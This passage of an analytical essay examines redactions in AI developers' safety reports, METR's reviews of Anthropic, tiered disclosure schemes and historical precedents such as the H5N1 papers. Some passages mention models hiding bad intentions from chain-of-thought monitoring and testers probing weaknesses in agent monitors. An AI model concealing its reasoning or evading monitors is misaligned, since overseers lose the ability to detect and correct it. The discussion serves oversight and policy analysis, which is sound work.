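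The fifth redaction was for "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the passage partly protects Anthropic's own defences. The longer label would have given readers a better idea of what was missing and revealed almost nothing to an attacker.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could release some information from one passage with little downside, but didn't identify the passage, so readers can't ask for that information. The redacted information didn't greatly influence METR's own conclusions.

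Redactions had mattered more in the pilot the year before. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged them reasonable but named two as material to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for Claude Opus 4 over an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

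Both redacted details supported Anthropic's case, and METR relied on them when it agreed that Opus 4 had limited abilities and that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the missing information, and the final public report disclosed that METR had received it. METR therefore went further than the fourth question requires. But it couldn't directly verify the computing estimate, so the public had to trust Anthropic as well as METR on that point.

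### What a reviewer learns by asking

A reviewer who reads only the redacted passages will miss anything the developer never wrote down. METR began the pilot by giving Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Comparing the public and full versions could not have revealed this error, because both would have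 contained it.

The checklist has limits as a test of honesty. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. An interview with one volunteer can correct an honest mistake, but it is unlikely to expose deliberate deception. METR published the questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

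A developer's private answers to a reviewer cause another problem for readers. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR dropped or softened several criticisms after Anthropic explained things privately, and marked where it had done so. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have put those explanations in the report. The four questions for reviewers in Section 3.6 don't cover this, because they are only about redactions.

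The chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report shows why outside reviewers should look beyond marked redactions. It had none, so a reviewer who checked only redactions would have had nothing to criticise. In May, METR (2026) found that the chapter didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The staff survey behind that conclusion provided little evidence about the overall risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the chapter alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

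Summarizing that review as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate but misleading, because a reviewer's judgment of the risk can differ from its judgment of the evidence. A developer that wants to look good will quote the judgment of the risk.

A reviewer's competence also depends on the subject. METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own, and its five reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research. None covers the weapons chapters, where a reviewer would need to know virology or chemistry. Anthropic's policy lets it divide a report among several specialists, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

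### When most of the evidence disappears

METR had its closest look inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic supplied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

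METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Readers can check only a little of what remains. One published finding is that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, which would mean its pace doubled. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further, so readers can't judge METR's reasons for thinking the company could go faster.

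A reviewer can more easily vouch for a hidden fact than for a hidden argument. If METR confirms that a score was above 60%, any competent person who saw the score would agree. But much of the evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about some of it, so another reviewer might have reached a different estimate from the same data. In a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Giving a second team access would help, but section 3.6 requires only one.

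Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

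The second reason, information hazard, is real, but it is also unusually convenient because it protects details a company would want to hide from competitors anyway. It is a persuasive reason to withhold the techniques behind the speed-up, but less so for measurements of the speed-up's size, unless those would reveal the techniques. METR has seen both kinds of evidence, so it could tell readers whether Anthropic could have published more of the measurements.

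METR published its review of the August report's automated-research chapter, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also stated that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. The review came out 83 days after the report, and Anthropic may publish its next report after only three months. METR was faster in March, when it published the Opus 4.6 review 29 days after receiving the first draft.

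### Who can stop a review?

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review but didn't use it. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed, and said none of its main conclusions depended on the missing information. It also wrote that it wanted companies to have the right to redact future reviews, but not to veto them.

The veto had limited power because Anthropic let METR tell people that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, outsiders would have noticed and asked why. But a veto can also affect what a reviewer writes. A team that has worked for weeks may soften a criticism so that the rest gets published, and nobody outside would see the original wording.

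In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic could still block or redact their METR review in the autumn, but removed nothing. They made minor changes after the company commented, but didn't alter any conclusions. They expected different terms for future work. Under section 3.6, reviewers in a full review can publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

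Companies had less control over METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered four developers. They could redact their own secrets but had no right to approve the report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The option to leave silently gave the companies another way to avoid bad publicity. METR wrote a private report for every participant before they approved any disclosures, so a company could have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn. The public report names four companies, but that list doesn't show whether a fifth started. Readers can't suspect a firm because of its silence, as economists expect them to, if they never learn that the firm was asked.

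METR stood by its statement that no unnoted redaction was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that it set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

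Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons between developers is a greater loss to the public, because they are one of the best ways to tell whether an omission was necessary or just convenient. Reed and colleagues showed this in their study of three companies' biology results.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
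|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, one checklist interview | Review before publication, to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Full report, draft internal review, written answers | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor point |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Redaction and silent exit | Some supporting detail |
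| Misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Research speed-up, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Redaction | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed the most material from the work for which METR had the most access to company data. An original investigation contains many new facts that the company has never had to protect before, while a review of an existing report contains mainly opinions about it, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive. But greater access won't automatically give the public more to read.

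### Payment and the next invitation

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could keep operating without any one company's goodwill.

METR does accept model access and free usage from the companies it assesses, and it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so money can't easily replace it. A donation-funded reviewer may therefore worry more about being invited back than about its budget, and METR's account of the four-company report suggests that this worry affected its decisions.

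Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem. It rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Individual reviewers and their managers also can't have family or romantic relationships with its staff or share a home with them. Reviewers shouldn't be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" work with AI companies. METR easily meets the revenue standard. Reputation is harder to judge, since much of METR's distinctiveness comes from the inside access companies give it.

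The company chooses the reviewer, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice. A developer that disliked a review could pick a more lenient reviewer next time without giving a reason. If a regulator assigned reviewers, or the law guaranteed them access, a reviewer could be critical without risking the chance to do the next review.

METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic. In its May review it called the company's evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned whether the company had missed its own warning threshold. Neither review disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR may simply have agreed, and its independence will only be fully tested when it thinks a risk is high and the developer doesn't.

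### The reviewer as a target

A developer's secrets might be easier to steal from an outside reviewer than from the developer. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later someone systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. That is reassuring, but it is METR's assessment of its own security, and outside review is supposed to remove the need to rely on self-assessment.

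The danger could grow as reviewers receive more. In a full review, Anthropic can redact only for legal reasons, and according to a footnote in the policy, it wouldn't withhold something merely because it is sensitive or might leak. A biology reviewer could therefore receive passages that are too dangerous to publish.

One more careful reader adds little risk of a leak when 200 or more employees already see the full report. The reviewer's computers are a bigger concern because they give attackers a second target, which fewer people may be guarding. METR limited this risk in the pilot by giving the draft to a small team before sharing information with the rest of its core staff.

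Reviewers could instead read the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises and take nothing with them when they leave. This works well for a virology protocol, which a specialist can assess in an afternoon, but less well for a large dataset that reviewers want to analyse with their own tools. It also lets the developer watch what they look at.

### Auditors and evaluators on the inside

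Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly audits from 2028. This solves the problem of access, because a developer can't turn away the auditor as it could a voluntary reviewer.

But compliance auditors address a different question from METR's reviewers. An auditor could correctly approve the redaction of a genuine trade secret, and readers would still know no more about the risk. Anthropic's own policy includes a similar check, a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, which expressly doesn't cover whether the outcomes were good. To make up for the missing text, the Illinois auditors would also have to tell the public which lawful redactions are material.

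Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company for an extended time so that they can notice things no report mentions. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 as part of a proposal to slow development of the most powerful models. McCandlish called METR's November assessment a good illustration of the idea, though it began before the commitment and was separate from it.

METR had already tried shorter versions. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, also with new findings. By trying to get past the monitoring, these testers could test its quality, which a reviewer who only reads a description has to take on trust.

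Evaluators who spend months at a company may start to see its problems as its staff do, and they depend on the company for their daily work. Their contracts should therefore specify, before the work starts, what they may publish. A contract could guarantee, for example, that evaluators can always state their overall view of the risk, how many redactions there are, and which ones are material. METR secured much of this for its November assessment.

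Readers also need to know how thorough a review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. METR's 2025 pilot used written answers and a single checklist interview, so it would presumably rank near the bottom. If reviewers printed the assurance level beside their verdict on each redaction, readers would know whether anyone had checked the hidden text against the developer's records or had only read it.

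## Who should see how much?

Outside reviewers, regulators, other developers, independent scientists and the public all have reason to see what a safety report leaves out, but some could do far more good or harm with it than others. Tiered disclosure gives these groups different amounts of detail and places different duties on them.

### The argument for tiers

The case has four premises:

1. Some details would help someone cause serious harm if a developer published them.
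2. The people who oversee the developer need some of those same details.
3. Someone can tell suitable readers from unsuitable ones and bind the suitable ones to secrecy.
4. The public can rely on what those readers report.

If all four hold, tiers work better than publishing everything or hiding everything.

The workaround in the invented virology test shows that some details are dangerous to publish. But once a restricted tier exists, people will put harmless details in it too. An official who releases something dangerous may lose her job, while one who restricts something harmless rarely hears about it. Suppose a report has 100 sensitive-looking passages, five of them dangerous. If a cautious official restricts those five and a fifth of the other 95, the restricted tier holds 24 passages, and only about one in five belongs there. This is a reason to make restrictions temporary and harder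 to impose, though the five passages are still dangerous to publish.

Overseers need some dangerous details because they can't judge the model's 70% score without knowing what the ten questions were about, but any new reader might leak those details. If each reader independently has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking a passage in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 10% with 20 readers and 63% with 200. Adding 20 overseers to 200 employees who already have the passage raises the chance only to 67%, so the developer's own access list matters more. If only a few employees have it, the 20 overseers would be the main risk.

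Selecting readers and binding them to secrecy tends to exclude critics and foreigners. Whoever chooses the readers will probably favour people with clearances and good connections, although a hostile expert may be more likely to find a mistake. People in other countries may face the same risk from a model but have no say in who reads about it. Critics may also refuse to sign a secrecy agreement because it could stop them from speaking about the subject later. The researchers who wanted Roche's Tamiflu data refused to sign such an agreement.

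Trusted readers may come to depend on the company, as METR's concern for its working relationships suggests, and the public can't rely on readers who do. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

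Showing a withheld detail to more readers, including critics, makes it harder for a developer to win them all over, but it also makes a leak more likely. The right number of readers therefore depends on how much damage that detail could do.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each found mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether journals should publish the two teams' papers. In autumn 2011 the board recommended publishing them without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and giving the full versions privately to scientists and health officials who needed them.

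The government endorsed the plan and said it would try to build a secure channel. By the board's next meeting, in March 2012, officials had given up. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, explains that part of the reason was export controls, which restrict sending weapons-related information abroad. Basic research is exempt as long as scientists share it openly, so the two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their results. The restriction made it harder to share the papers with the foreign experts they were meant to reach. Even the board needed export licences to show the papers to foreign experts at its meeting, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies.

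The law was only one obstacle. Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* lists questions that the government would have had to answer:

- Which results belong in the restricted tier?
- Who stores them?
- How does a future researcher qualify to read them?
- What happens to a reader who passes them on?

The World Health Organization worried that countries would send fewer flu samples to foreign laboratories if they couldn't see the results. The editors of *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's paper, said they would not restrict papers to selected readers in future, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for doing so. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might solve these problems, since the government already vetted scientists who handle dangerous pathogens.

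Without a way to share the details with only some people, the board had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not at all. It reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. Board member Michael Imperiale told NPR that officials had ruled out limited sharing, which NPR described as a big reason for the change.

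The majority had two other reasons, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). They thought that the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters believed that an attacker could immediately use Fouchier's paper, and that existing surveillance was too slow to benefit much from it.

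The board had also received a classified briefing. Its acting chair, Paul Keim, testified in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 112-535* that many members left the briefing thinking that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers could damage fragile international agreements. The public could not check either claim, so even the decision to publish relied partly on secret evidence.

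The board didn't rank its reasons, so nobody can say how the vote would have gone if the channel had existed. Four changed votes would have reversed the result on Fouchier's paper. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, board member Michael Osterholm accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of slanting the agenda of the second review, and the agency denied it. The NIH had funded both experiments, so it was poorly placed to reassure critics that the process was neutral.

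The board unanimously supported building a channel for restricted sharing in future cases, including the members who had voted against Fouchier's paper. A developer or regulator that wants tiered access for AI should arrange the legal permissions, secure storage and list of readers before anyone needs them. Lacking a channel would probably lead to more secrecy in AI, because a developer that can't share a finding safely can leave it out, whereas scientists and journals wanted to publish the flu papers.

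### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

American chemical plants have had a tiered system for much longer. Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must file plans with the Environmental Protection Agency that estimate how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case, and how many people live within that distance. The agency intended to put the full plans online, but the FBI and others warned that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress restricted access to the worst-case scenarios, and rules adopted a year later provided for at least 50 federal reading rooms where people could read them.

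A visitor shows official photo identification, signs in and reads the scenarios on paper. She may take notes but not make copies. Each month she can read the scenarios for about ten plants anywhere in the country, plus any number that could affect the area where she lives or works. At that rate, one person would need about a century to get through the roughly 12,000 plants in the programme. Officials can be punished for disclosing the scenarios without permission, but the law doesn't bind ordinary visitors to secrecy. The monthly limit makes a national target list very slow to compile, so the government doesn't have to decide which members of the public it trusts.

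There is little public evidence on how many people visit the rooms. Travel, office hours and identity checks probably also deter many harmless readers. Journalists have still used the underlying filings. In 2011 the Center for Public Integrity and ABC News used refineries' worst-case scenarios to report that at least 16 million Americans lived in the possible path of a hydrofluoric acid leak.

Access to the less sensitive parts of the plans has changed more often. The agency took them off its website after the attacks of September 2001, released an online search tool in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025. People who had relied on the tool had to go back to reading rooms and records requests.

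Limiting how much each visitor can see works for information about chemical plants because most of the danger comes from combining many scenarios. It would not work for the virology workaround, which a visitor could copy down in one sitting. It might work for a large set of test questions, because the danger comes mainly from having the whole set.

### Three proposals from 2026

Navaie proposes a "disclosure ladder" for AI safety research. At the lowest level, researchers publish everything the law allows. At the next, they redact dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and record why. Under controlled access, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders. Under delayed release, they announce now that the material exists and publish it once the risk has fallen. A finding may need two levels at once, because delayed release determines when material is published, while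 the other levels determine who can see it. For example, a laboratory could share a jailbreak with vetted testers today and publish it after the vulnerability is fixed.

A committee decides each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an expert in the subject, and it must answer five questions in writing:

1. Who could misuse the material, and how?
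2. How likely and how severe is the harm?
3. Could redaction or controlled access reduce it?
4. Which level of the ladder applies?
5. When will someone reconsider?

A missing answer gives the committee a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log shows what kind of material the researchers withheld, the level, the review date and the names of the members who signed.

Anyone can challenge a restriction, including one that has outlasted its review date, or the makeup of the committee. A new committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members had no part in the original decision. This is a weak guarantee, because up to half the members may be judging their own work. The lead researcher also has an interest in the first decision. Publishing the members' names makes them accountable, but it also shows thieves and foreign spies who has read the dangerous material.

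Navaie presents the whole code as an untested proposal. He tried its scoring system on eight papers, which shows that people can apply the scores but not that the committee or the appeals would work. He also expects a laboratory that adopts the code on its own to take on burdens that its rivals avoid, so he wants journals, funders or regulators to require it.

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts on risk models, which break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate the likelihood of each. Participants supported sharing the main insights widely while keeping detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Some thought that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, and less sensitive. That seems right for many cyberattacks, whose usual stages are already public. In biology, however, the structure may be the dangerous part, because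 it could show an attacker which step to concentrate on.

Participants also worried that developers would hide risks they hadn't yet fixed if disclosing them could lead to lawsuits. They suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Hattingh mentions a proposed federal liability law that would give such protection only to developers that publish safety information, and would let them redact trade secrets only if those were unrelated to the product's safety. This would give developers a reason to keep the restricted tier small.

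*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies tiered disclosure to models that developers use for their own research and operations. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. For example, the public might learn that a model writes code and generates training data, and an auditor would learn where in the training process it does so. Some facts, such as which public model an internal one is related to, could go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

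If developers can't disclose everything at once, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects:

- the worrying behaviour that the developer watches for, and its planned response;
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

| | Navaie | Jackson and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
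|---|---|---|---|
| **Material covered** | Safety research | Risk models | Models used internally |
| **Who decides what to restrict** | A committee with at least one outsider | Left open | The developer, for now |
| **When someone looks again** | On a date or condition set for each restriction | Left open | At least every 90 days, when a new report is due |
| **Appeal** | To a partly new committee | Left open | None |

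Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, and they haven't analysed what the reports would cost. They also suggest that outside reviewers could keep embarrassing findings about a company's governance confidential so that the company cooperates more. That may lead to franker conversations, but it gives the public less reason to rely on trusted readers, because a reviewer who reports no problems may be withholding an embarrassing finding.

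### One biology finding, from decision to expiry

The invented virology test can show how a complete design might work. The times and prices below are also invented.

| Detail | Who gets it | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| The number of hazardous questions (ten) and the scores on them (70% for the model, 45% for virologists) | Everyone, on release day | No restriction |
| The contractor's name | The regulator and an outside reviewer | After two years, unless the developer justifies an extension |
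| The step that the questions covered | The regulator, the reviewer, and biosecurity staff at other developers | When a yearly review finds it safe |
| The workaround | The panel that rules on it, and specialists who could develop a defence | When a yearly review finds it safe |

Other developers need to know the step to test their own models on it, but they don't need the workaround. The specialists would read the workaround in a secure room and leave without notes.

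The developer proposes the restrictions and answers Navaie's five questions, but it doesn't vote. The regulator appoints a panel of three to decide: a virologist, a security specialist and a scientist nominated by independent research groups. The disputed text stays hidden while the panel considers it, for up to ten working days. The panel then publishes a log entry, which might read: "We have withheld the subject of ten questions and one laboratory method for public safety. The hidden text makes the risk look higher than the overall score does." The regulator publishes the names of everyone eligible to serve, but not who read this passage.

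Anyone can object to a redaction without having seen the text. A critic might argue, for example, that textbooks already describe every step the questions could cover. Objectors can also nominate a qualified scientist, including one from abroad, to read the passage under a secrecy agreement and argue their side. The regulator must give reasons if it rejects the nominee. Three new panellists rule within 30 days, and the passage stays secret in the meantime. After the bird flu case, the regulator should obtain any export licences for foreign readers in advance, or let a foreign regulator run its own panel.

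The restriction on the contractor's name lapses unless the developer acts to keep it, because the main danger is that it stays in place after everyone has forgotten about it. The safety restrictions continue until a panel lifts them, because a weapons method shouldn't become public just because someone missed a deadline. Panels may renew these restrictions out of habit, so the log shows how often each one has been renewed, and at least two of the three panellists must be new at each yearly review. The review happens earlier if there is a new vaccine or if a publication has already revealed the method.

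Reviewing one safety restriction might cost about $30,600. Suppose three panellists each spend two days on the first decision, or six working days in all. An appeal takes nine working days, and critics appeal one decision in five, which adds 1.8 days on average. Five yearly reviews at half a day per panellist add 7.5 days. The total is 15.3 working days, at $2,000 a day. A report with eight safety restrictions, the number of public safety gaps counted in Anthropic's February report, would cost about $245,000 to review. That is less than 0.05% of a developer's yearly revenue if it earns $500 million.

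Finding enough experts would be harder than finding the money. If ten developers each published four such reports a year, the panels would need about 4,900 working days for each year's restrictions, or 22 people working full time. That is about half the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit, which probably has few virologists. The panels would have much less work if later reports mostly repeated restrictions that a panel had already approved.

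The regulator could charge the developer for each restriction, which would cover the cost and discourage unnecessary ones. But a developer could avoid the fee by leaving the finding out of the report. Navaie's proposal for random spot-checks would help if inspectors compared reports with the developer's test records. If they checked one report in four and always caught the omission, a fine above about $122,000 would make dodging the $30,600 fee unprofitable. A developer trying to hide an alarming score would have much more at stake than the fee, so deterring it would require a far larger fine.
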